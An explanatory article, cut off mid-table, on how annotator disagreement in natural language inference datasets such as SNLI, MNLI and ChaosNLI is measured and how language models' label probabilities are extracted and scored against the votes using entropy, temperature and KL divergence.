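# Scoring language models against annotator disagreement in natural language inference

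## What is natural language inference, and how often do its annotators disagree?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A reader takes one sentence, the premise, as true and chooses one of three labels for the other, the hypothesis. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, *contradiction* means that it is false, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of such pairs, mostly to train and test language models, which assign probabilities to text. Models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model's answer matches the label that most human annotators chose (the majority label).

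Accuracy works well where annotators agree. But they disagree on many pairs, and the majority label is the same whether the vote was 93 to 7 or 51 to 49. Another scoring method compares the full split of votes with the probabilities the model gives the three labels. That comparison is only as good as the votes, so it matters how researchers collected them, on which sentences, and whether a second group of annotators would vote the same way.

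### The task

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes an example from the instructions given to the people who wrote its data. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the caption doesn't settle whether it is true of the photo. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs can't run and sit at once.

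Even an easy case like this one depends on the unstated assumption that both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they describe two. The researchers tied every pair to a single photographed scene to limit this problem, though they concede that this does not remove it.

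In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. NLI research has mostly used a looser definition from Ido Dagan and colleagues, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount the debate that followed. Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted exact rules, including rules on how much world knowledge a reader may use. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people and that models should learn the inferences people actually make. The large datasets follow Manning's approach. They give annotators a few lines of instruction and some examples, so when annotators disagree, there is often no rule that shows which side is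 wrong.

### Five votes per item

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to build the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides, government reports and telephone calls.

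At this stage each pair has one label, which records what the writer intended, but other readers may interpret the sentence differently. Both teams therefore showed each pair in the development and test sets (the portions that researchers hold back from training) to four other workers, who each chose a label. Counting the writer's label, each of these pairs has five votes. A label with at least three votes becomes the majority label, called the gold label in the corpora. If no label gets three votes, the pair is marked with a dash instead, and standard evaluations skip it.

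The published results of this check are almost identical for the two corpora.

| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five votes agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Majority label is the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Majority label differs from the writer's | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Single votes that match the majority label | 89.0% | 88.7% |

About four pairs in ten have at least one dissenting vote. Bowman and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, so annotators agreed least on neutral. Bowman and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the limits of large crowdsourcing efforts and partly to uncertainty inherent in the task, and they judged overall agreement to be very high.

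Standard evaluation drops only the few pairs without a majority label. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) kept 9,842 SNLI pairs and 9,815 MNLI pairs from development sets of 10,000 each. Most of the disagreement remains after this filter, but it doesn't affect the score, because a pair whose label won three votes out of five counts as much as a unanimous one.

### The annotation distribution and its entropy

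The simplest way to keep the split is to record the share of votes each label received. If *n*ᵢ annotators chose label *i*, its share is *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / (total votes), and the three shares together are the item's annotation distribution, *p*. For example, one SNLI pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so *p* = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with the labels in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

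Entropy turns such a distribution into a single number for how spread out the votes are:

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

A label with no votes contributes zero to the sum. With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. For the umbrella pair, the two labels with a 0.2 share each contribute −0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.322 and the neutral label contributes −0.6 × ln 0.6 = 0.306, so the entropy is 0.322 + 0.306 + 0.322 = 0.950 nats. With three labels, entropy ranges from zero for a unanimous vote to ln 3, or about 1.099 nats, for an even split.

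Many papers use the logarithm to base 2 instead, which gives the entropy in bits. One nat is about 1.443 bits, and the maximum for three labels is 1.585 bits. Papers do not always state the unit, and a reader who confuses the two units will misjudge an item's disagreement by up to 44%.

### Is the disagreement real?

Five annotators might disagree about a pair only because one of them was tired or clicked the wrong button. To test whether such errors explain the disagreement, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and showed every pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", recorded as a number from −50 to 50, instead of choosing among three labels. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of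 39 ratings each.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that if every pair has one true answer and raters merely miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer, with a wider curve for harder pairs. If raters instead understand the pair in different ways, the ratings should cluster in more than one place. For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use as many curves as the data seemed to need. They then checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability. Holding back ratings tests whether the pattern is reproducible, because a second cluster caused by a few careless clicks would not help predict other people's answers.

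Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the unseen ratings better. On 20% of the pairs it gave a second curve more than a fifth of the total weight, and it rarely needed a third. The answer to one such pair depends on whether swatting something is by definition forceful, and the answer to another depends on whether a person who confesses something must be telling the truth. Most pairs had a single centre, however, so the result does not mean that NLI items in general lack a consensus answer. The 20% is also not an estimate of how often votes over three labels would split, because a single wide curve that straddles the line between neutral and entailment also produces a divided vote, even though annotators did not have two distinct readings of the sentences.

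Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagree because isolated sentences leave too much unsaid, and found that more context brought more disagreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia and swapped one word for a related word. Some raters judged only the two words, others the two sentences, and others a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The average variance of the (rescaled) ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Long texts are tiring, which could raise the variance by itself. But the advantage of the mixture over the single curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, and tiredness alone should not create separate peaks in the ratings. That advantage barely changed between sentences and paragraphs (0.22). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory, but it casts doubt on the idea that adding context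 would easily remove the disagreement.

### A hundred votes per item: ChaosNLI

Slider ratings don't correspond neatly to the three labels that models learn to predict. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) kept the three labels and collected more votes. Most later work on this subject relies on their dataset, ChaosNLI.

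They did not re-annotate whole corpora. From the SNLI development set, and from the half of the MNLI development set whose genres also occur in the training data (the "matched" half), they took only the items on which exactly three of the five original votes agreed. The umbrella pair qualifies, with its three votes for neutral. This gave 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items, and each received 100 new votes. (ChaosNLI has a further part of 1,532 items from a different task, in which the annotator picks the better of two explanations for a short story. It has no premise and hypothesis in the sense used here.)

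Annotators saw one pair at a time and decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. If they felt uncertain, they were to choose the best category. A single vote therefore doesn't show how sure the annotator was, and if all the annotators hesitate but lean the same way, the item will look unanimous.

Quality control was awkward for a project of this kind. The normal method is to distrust annotators who disagree with the others, but here disagreement was the thing that Nie and colleagues wanted to measure. They got round this with a separate pool of items that have an uncontroversial answer. They sampled pairs from the training sets, collected 50 votes on each, and kept those on which more than 95% of the votes went to one label. Those pairs then served as checks at every stage:

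- A newcomer first faced five easy pairs from the pool, and a single mistake barred them from the work.
- Next came 10 to 12 more pairs, with a correction after each error. Anyone with less than 75% right could not go on.
- During the real work, one pair in ten was a hidden check. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone who fell below 75% on these or who missed four in a row.

On the NLI items, 39.9% of candidates failed the entry test, and later checks removed another 14.1%. Those who stayed settled at about 92% accuracy on the check items. The SNLI part had 1,639 voters, who took a median of 10 seconds per item, and the MNLI part had 1,744, who took 13. The votes are quick, everyday judgements, and the screening makes random clicking an unlikely source of the split votes, though a voter who reads easy pairs well could still pass and misread a hard one.

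The new majority label differed from the old one on 24.97% of the SNLI items and 31.77% of the MNLI items. The items that changed label make up 3.78% and 5.08% of the full development sets of 10,000. These last two figures are lower bounds, since Nie and colleagues did not re-annotate the other items, whose labels might also have changed.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared slider ratings with the original labels on pairs that nobody had picked for their disagreement. When they cut the slider into three equal parts and took the most common answer, it matched the original label on 79.0% of the SNLI pairs and 70.7% of the MNLI pairs. These figures are a poor guide to the error rate in the test sets, because the pairs came from the training sets, where most pairs have only the writer's label, and because the cut points on the slider are arbitrary.

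In the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the number of items with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741 between the two rounds of voting, while neutral fell from 721 to 583 and contradiction from 365 to 275. In the SNLI part, neutral rose from 677 to 813. Nie and colleagues suspect that the mix of genres in MNLI has something to do with the difference, but leave the explanation to later work. The two rounds also used different workers and worded the question differently, so the larger number of votes may not be the only reason the labels changed.

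Some of the supposedly contested items drew little disagreement once they had 100 votes each. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) grouped the 1,599 MNLI items by how many votes the leading label received. It had more than 80 votes on 289 items and fewer than 60 on 604. The paper mainly examines why annotators disagree, and the causes it lists include vague words, unclear task instructions and annotators' habits.

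Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) print one MNLI item in full in *Chaos NLI*, the page that accompanies the data. The premise reports that four categories of emissions are down substantially but reach only part of a proposed cap, and the hypothesis is "The downturn in the emission categories simply isn't enough in our estimation." The original five votes were three for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, the same split as for the umbrella pair, with an entropy of 0.950 nats. The hundred new votes were 76 for entailment, 20 for neutral and 4 for contradiction. The majority label changed from neutral to entailment, and the entropy fell to 0.659 nats, which the data file lists as 0.951 because it gives entropies in bits.

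### Disputed by design

ChaosNLI includes only items on which exactly three of the five original annotators chose the same label. Its 1,514 SNLI items are about 15% of the SNLI development set, and its 1,599 MNLI items are about 16% of the MNLI development set. The rule excludes unanimous items, which make up about 58% of the validated pairs, and items with a four-to-one vote, which make up roughly another quarter. Nie and colleagues say they chose low-agreement items on purpose, to focus on human disagreement. But the rule also excludes the most divided items, the roughly 2% with a 2-2-1 vote and no majority label.

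A small pilot gives an idea of how different the missing items are. Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had all agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, against 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. (Both figures are almost certainly in bits, like the released data. In nats they would be about 0.21 and 0.55.) Five matching votes therefore do not guarantee that the next 50 people will agree. But the gap is large, and an average over ChaosNLI describes only the disputed part of the corpora.

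The selection can affect conclusions about language as well as averages. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied hypotheses with words such as *no*, *few*, *most* and *only*, which interfere with simple inferences. For example, "some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not entail "no animals bark". In ChaosNLI, the votes on such hypotheses were somewhat more spread out. Cliff's delta was 0.284, which means that in a random pair with one item of each kind, the item with the special word is 28 percentage points more likely to have the higher entropy than the lower. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, then used the same program for detecting these words on the full SNLI and MNLI development sets, following a plan fixed in advance. The pattern did not replicate. All seven comparisons pointed slightly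 the other way, and the largest delta was 0.059, below the threshold of 0.10 that Choi had set for an effect large enough to matter.

The comparison is imperfect because the full sets have only five votes per item, so the replication had to use a much coarser measure of agreement, and because the original effect was sensitive to mistakes by the word-spotting program. Still, a coarser measure would normally shrink an effect towards zero, not reverse it. It is safest to assume that a regularity found in ChaosNLI, or a model's score on it, holds only for items with three out of five votes until someone has checked it elsewhere.

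### Four items

Four items from ChaosNLI cover most of the ways a hundred annotators can vote. Nie and colleagues print the first three in their paper.

In the parachute item, the premise is that the sun is rising and "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. The paper lists entailment as the majority label, which can only be a tie-break. Choi counts 28 items among the 3,113 with a tie for the most common label and leaves them out of any analysis that needs a majority label.

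In one item, the premise describes a woman in a tan top and jeans sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Most of the original annotators chose entailment. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment, presumably because a person can wear headphones without listening to music.

The pistols item comes from a work of fiction. In the premise, someone sees "Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols." The original majority was neutral, but the new vote was 94 for entailment, 5 for neutral and 1 for contradiction.

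The last item comes from Madaan and colleagues, who give it as an example of a large model's answer matching the original label but not the most common choice among the hundred new votes. The premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." The original label was contradiction, but 48 people chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral, so no label had a majority. The hypothesis contradicts the premise if "sorry" is a real apology, but restates it if "sorry" is a brusque turn of phrase.

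| Item | Corpus | Original five votes | Hundred new votes | Entropy of the new votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | SNLI | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | E50 N50 | 0.693 nats |
| Headphones | SNLI | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | N93 E7 | 0.254 nats |
| Pistols | MNLI | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | E94 N5 C1 | 0.254 nats |
| "Sorry" | MNLI | 3 contradiction, 2 other | E48 C40 N12 | 0.973 nats |

The parachute and headphones items started with the same five votes, three for entailment and two for neutral, which gives an entropy of 0.673 nats. After a hundred more votes, the parachute item was tied, while the headphones item was nearly unanimous for neutral. In the table, headphones and pistols have nearly the same entropy, though annotators agreed on neutral for headphones and on entailment for pistols. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which label has which share, so a model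 could match the entropy of the human votes on both items and still put its confidence on the wrong label each time.

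## How is a probability distribution over labels obtained from a language model?

The annotation distribution *p* comes from counting votes. The model distribution *q* can come from the network's internal scores, from a count of repeated answers, or from percentages that the model writes out on request. These methods often give different distributions. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested three models on an international survey of values. The written percentages and the internal scores favoured the same answer on only 56% to 68% of the questions. A model's score against human votes therefore depends partly on how *q* is obtained.

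### The softmax of a fine-tuned classifier

Before general-purpose chat models, most NLI systems were classifiers. Researchers took a network that already had general training on text, such as BERT, gave it a final layer with one output per label, and trained it further on SNLI or MNLI (fine-tuning). For each pair of sentences, such a network produces three raw scores, or logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

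*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

For the "Sorry" item from ChaosNLI, 48 annotators chose entailment, 12 chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. As an invented example, a model might give these labels scores of 16, 14 and 15. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so we can subtract 14 from each to get 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 2.718, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives *q* = (0.665, 0.090, 0.245).

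A classifier normally reports only its most probable label, and accuracy scoring ignores the rest of *q*. The network's final layer divides all the probability among the available labels, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out. However, most training pairs carry a single label, so training rewards the classifier for certainty even on pairs that people would label differently. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, conclude that such a classifier can at best learn the label variation it has observed. Any further spread comes from the network's limited capacity and from regularisation, the training penalties that discourage extreme fits.

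### The answer tokens of a multiple-choice prompt

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, and has no layer for NLI labels, so the evaluator has to write a prompt in which the next token is the answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with ChaosNLI in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked the model whether a statement is true, undetermined or false given the context, listed the options as A, B and C, and told it to start its answer with a single letter. They then read the model's scores for the three letters at the first position of the answer. Letters are convenient because each is one token, while a word such as "entailment" may take several.

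A model can also put probability on tokens other than the answer letters. Suppose that the model in the example puts 10% on openings such as "The" or "Sure". The letters then have 0.599, 0.081 and 0.220, and the evaluator divides each by their total, 0.9, to recover the distribution above. This renormalisation assumes that the lost 10% would have split in the same proportions, which the evaluator cannot check from the first token. It also hides how much probability was lost, since the result sums to 1 even if the model put only 2% on the letters. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tests whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of words, avoids relying on one answer's probability because a low probability for "Covered" does not imply a high one for "NotCovered" when other tokens can take the rest.

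Chen and colleagues also depart from the softmax, dividing each letter's raw score by the sum of the three. They argue that the exponential alters the entropy of the scores. In the example, their method gives (0.356, 0.311, 0.333), which is nearly uniform. The result depends on an arbitrary offset, since adding 10 to every score would flatten it further but leave the softmax unchanged. It also doesn't match how often the model would give each answer, because the model samples its answers from the softmax. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their analyses with a heavily flattened softmax and reached the same conclusions, but their distances from the human votes are not comparable with those from an ordinary softmax.

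Commercial services that release token probabilities usually give log probabilities instead of raw scores. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the softmax is the same for either, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels. However, OpenAI's interface lists only the 20 most probable tokens. If a label's letter is missing from the list, its probability is between zero and the twentieth token's, and an evaluator who records zero risks an infinite penalty under KL divergence.

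### Wording, examples and option order

The letter with the highest first-token probability is not always the answer the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on opinion questions for six instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow users' requests). They differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, since a model can give "B" the highest probability among the letters and then decline to answer. The models date from 2023 and the mismatch shrank with size, so these figures show that first-token probabilities can mislead, but they don't estimate how often this happens in current systems.

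In the same experiments, a formatting example strongly affected the result. When the prompt included a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, the figure was 32.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that worked examples are poorly suited to subjective questions, because such questions have no correct answer to demonstrate.

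NLI evaluators can't just drop the examples, though. Madaan and colleagues scored letter choices for six Llama and Mistral base models (models without instruction training) and found poor accuracy on SNLI and MNLI with no examples. One example improved accuracy greatly, going beyond three or four added little, and accuracy levelled off at around ten. Those results cover only the top label. The labels in the examples may affect the distribution as much as the number of examples does, and an evaluator can vary the labels to see how much *q* changes.

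Models may also favour a position in the list, whatever its content. Wang and colleagues asked every question ten times with the options shuffled, and Chen and colleagues also varied the assignment of letters to labels. Three labels have only six possible orders, so an NLI evaluator can run them all and average each label's probability. Averaging cancels a general preference for A, but a model that always picks the first option with complete confidence then gets a probability of one third for each label, as if it were undecided.

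### Temperature

Temperature is a positive number, *T*, that divides every raw score before the softmax:

*q*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures move probability towards the top label, which gets all of it as *T* approaches zero. Higher temperatures move the probability of each of the three labels towards one third. The labels stay in the same order when ranked by probability. Evaluators without the raw scores can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and renormalising.

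| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (invented) | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| *q* at *T* = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| *q* at *T* = 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| *q* at *T* = 1.44 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| *q* at *T* = 2 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| Human votes | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

In the votes, entailment is four times as common as neutral, and a temperature of 1.44 reproduces that ratio. Contradiction is 3.3 times as common as neutral in the votes, but only twice as probable in the model at this temperature. A temperature of 0.83 would correct the second ratio but make entailment 11 times as probable as neutral. No single temperature fits both ratios, because the differences between the model's scores have the wrong proportions. Temperature can correct the distribution's sharpness, but the mismatch that remains at the best temperature comes from its shape.

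*DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a metric to compare vision-language models with children and adults. It multiplies the scores by β, which is the same as 1/*T*, and reports the KL divergence from people to model at the β that minimizes the average over all items. The same β must be used for every item, because fitting it to each one would let the evaluator flatten the model's distribution exactly where people disagree, using the votes the model is meant to predict. A shared β carries no information about any particular item, so it can't correct a model that ranks the labels wrongly or that gives flat distributions on easy items and peaked ones on disputed items.

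Tan and colleagues choose β on the same items that they score, which makes the model look slightly better than it is. Fitting the temperature on some items and scoring on others is cleaner. Overfitting is a small risk with only one number to fit, but the choice of fitting items still matters. A temperature fitted to the disputed items in ChaosNLI will probably be too high for the unanimous items that make up most of SNLI and MNLI.

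The share of a model's error that comes from overly sharp probabilities varies a lot between models. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared models' answers with those of demographic groups on survey questions and book preferences, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, from 0 to 1). GPT-4's token probabilities were 0.550 away from the human answers, worse than the 0.363 of a uniform distribution. Rescaling by temperature reduced the distance to 0.273. For Llama 3 70B, rescaling only reduced it from 0.495 to 0.469, which suggests that the larger problem was which answers the model favoured.

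### Counting repeated answers

Where token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) estimates the probability of a class as the number of answers in that class divided by the number of valid answers. The label is read from the finished text, so a polite opening doesn't affect the count. The counts estimate *q* at the sampling temperature, so they estimate the model's own distribution only when *T* = 1.

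The main weakness of sampling is that small samples give noisy estimates. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses 10 samples at temperature 1 for models that do not release token probabilities. With 10 samples from the distribution in the worked example, neutral (probability 0.090) would not appear 39% of the time, and the estimate for entailment would typically be off by about 0.15. Adjusting the temperature afterwards can't fix a zero count, since zero to any positive power is still zero. Larger samples are also noisy. Meister and colleagues found that even 30 perfect draws from the human distribution gave an estimate 0.115 away from it on average.

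More samples do not help if the model nearly always gives the same answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly asked to name one travel destination almost always chose the same one, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. In an experiment closer to NLI, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of how likely an inference is. The human ratings had three peaks, with many in the middle of the scale, while the models' ratings had two peaks and few in the middle. Prompts that gave the model a persona did not produce human-level variation.

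### Asking for percentages

The evaluator can also ask the model to write the distribution, for example as a percentage for each option. This takes one call and works with labels of any length. Meister and colleagues found that this method worked best for the survey and book questions. GPT-4's written percentages were 0.229 away from the human answers, compared with 0.273 for its rescaled token probabilities. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency for most general-purpose models on behavioural-science tasks, but the opposite for models trained specifically on behavioural data. One of these specialised models, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the evaluators sampled its answers and last when they asked for a distribution.

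The written percentages may not match the model's own behaviour. In Arabi, Smith and Yadav's *Sample What You Say* (2026), a small open model had to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. It gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678, although it could state the parameters of most such distributions correctly. Larger untrained models did no better overall, and the best fix without training removed only 19% of the error. In the travel experiment, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions) between the written distribution and the repeated single choices was 0.64 at temperature 0.2 and 0.61 at temperature 1. Both values are large, even if the units are bits, in which the maximum is 1.

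Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error on six models and three opinion datasets. They divided entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread. The average was 0.75 for human answers, 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for written percentages, so token probabilities were much too sharp and written percentages slightly too flat. On the values survey, the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the top human answer, so written percentages did better mainly because their spread was closer to that of human answers.

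That spread can give a model a better score than it deserves. One of the models in the study, OLMo-3.1-32B, had seen almost no Mongolian text, yet its written percentages matched survey answers from Mongolia more closely than those from all but one of 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's answers being spread almost evenly across the options, so that any flat forecast would match them well.

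Pavlovic and Poesio found the opposite ranking. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether texts were offensive or abusive, using 101 items from each of three datasets. On the Brexit dataset, the total variation distance from the annotators' votes was 0.36 for written percentages and 0.12 to 0.13 for sampled answers and token probabilities. Sampled answers did better mainly on items where all annotators agreed, which make up 69% of the full Brexit dataset. The ranking therefore seems to depend partly on how contested the items are. Since ChaosNLI is contested by design, written percentages may well do better on it, for the same reason that they did for Mongolia.

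### Reading the answer after a chain of reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first token of their output belongs to the reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore let the model reason, insert a marker that ends the reasoning, and add the words "Based on the reasoning so far, the Answer is:". They then read the letter scores as before. They also cut the reasoning short at ten points to see how the scores change as the reasoning progresses.

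The result depends on the particular chain. If *r* is a chain of reasoning, the model's overall distribution is an average over all the chains it might write:

*q*ᵢ = Σᵣ P(*r*) P(*i* | *r*)

One chain supplies only one of the terms P(*i* | *r*). Suppose that a model reaches entailment in 60% of its chains and neutral in the other 40%, each time with near certainty. The label probabilities after any single chain are then close to (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), while the overall distribution is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Estimating the overall distribution requires sampling several chains and averaging their label probabilities, which takes about as much computation as counting answers.

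Chen and colleagues tested how much the reasoning matters by giving each of seven models the reasoning written by each of the others. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the source of the reasoning explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variance in distance from the human votes. The model reading the reasoning explained 83.3% of the variance in distance. They attribute the effect on accuracy to the explicit verdict that usually ends the reasoning, such as "So, A must be the correct choice". The distance figures deserve more caution, because dividing raw scores by their sum shrinks the difference between a confident answer and a hesitant one. The published scores are needed to judge whether reasoning brings a model closer to the votes.

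### Which commercial models release token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its scores directly. Among commercial services, Liu and colleagues obtained token probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newest models are less open:

- **OpenAI:** Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. They did get them from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but several of these models failed when asked for two or more alternatives per token, and a distribution over three labels needs at least three. OpenAI's model guide lists a no-reasoning setting for GPT-6.1 Terra and none for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Sol will be out of reach if the same rule applies.
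- **Google:** Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request up to 20 alternatives per token. But a developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return nothing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still works.
- **Anthropic:** According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities and gives one answer per request. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards also reject any temperature below 1, and the interface caps higher values at 1.

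Many of the strongest commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so evaluators have to sample repeatedly or ask the model to write percentages. They can't fit a temperature without the raw scores. With sampling, they need thousands of calls to tell a label with a probability of 0.001 from one with zero. If switching reasoning off restores the token probabilities, the resulting distribution comes from a system that behaves differently from the one most people use. A ranking that uses token probabilities from GPT-4.1 and 10 samples each from newer models reflects differences between extraction methods as well as between models.

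### Confidence or forecast?

Even a perfectly measured *q* can be interpreted in two ways. Baan and colleagues describe one as uncertainty about the model's own error. Under this interpretation, *q* should be calibrated across many items, each with one correct label, so when the top label has probability 0.9, it should be correct for about 90 of 100 items. The other interpretation is uncertainty about human labels. In this case, the probability of a label should equal the share of annotators who would choose it for each individual item.

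On the parachute item from ChaosNLI, which split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, (0.5, 0.5, 0) could be a confident forecast that people will split evenly. If the probabilities are for a single right answer, the same numbers mean that either label is equally likely to be it. On the headphones item, where 93 of 100 people chose neutral, a good forecast gives neutral 0.93, but a confident prediction of the majority label should give it nearly 1.

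Baan and colleagues argue that both kinds of uncertainty matter and that one distribution can't represent both. They would reserve *q* for human labels and handle the model's own uncertainty by other means, such as a separate module that predicts errors or methods that represent uncertainty about the network's parameters. They acknowledge the objection that an evaluation can be useful even when it tests for something nobody designed the model to do. Scoring *q* against annotators' votes treats it as an estimate of the distribution of human labels, however the model was trained, so a model that is well calibrated about the majority label may still score poorly.

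The extraction methods also differ in the question the model is given. Chen and colleagues tell the model to select one option, which invites its own best answer. Liu and colleagues, who request written percentages, ask the model how a group of people would respond. This difference may explain some of the gap between token probabilities and written percentages. An evaluator could separate the effect of the question from that of the extraction method by asking for percentages twice, once for how likely each label is to be correct and once for how 100 annotators would vote.

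## How does KL divergence score a prediction against the votes?

Once an evaluator has the vote shares *p* and the model's probabilities *q* for an item, the next step is to measure how far apart they are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The sum has one term per label. If the model gives a label its share of the votes, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the label adds nothing. A label that gets too little probability adds a positive term, and one that gets too much adds a negative term. The factor *p*ᵢ makes the same ratio count more on a label with 48 votes than on a label with 2. A label without votes adds zero, by the same convention as for entropy, but any probability the model puts there still raises the divergence because it leaves less for the other labels.

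### Four predictions for one item

The votes on ChaosNLI's parachute item split evenly between entailment and neutral, so *p* = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Four possible predictions score as follows.

| *q* (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Entailment term | Neutral term | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.0527 | 0.0527 | 0.105 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.2027 | 0.2027 | 0.405 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | −0.2939 | 0.8574 | 0.564 |
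| (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) | −0.3415 | 2.0087 | 1.667 |

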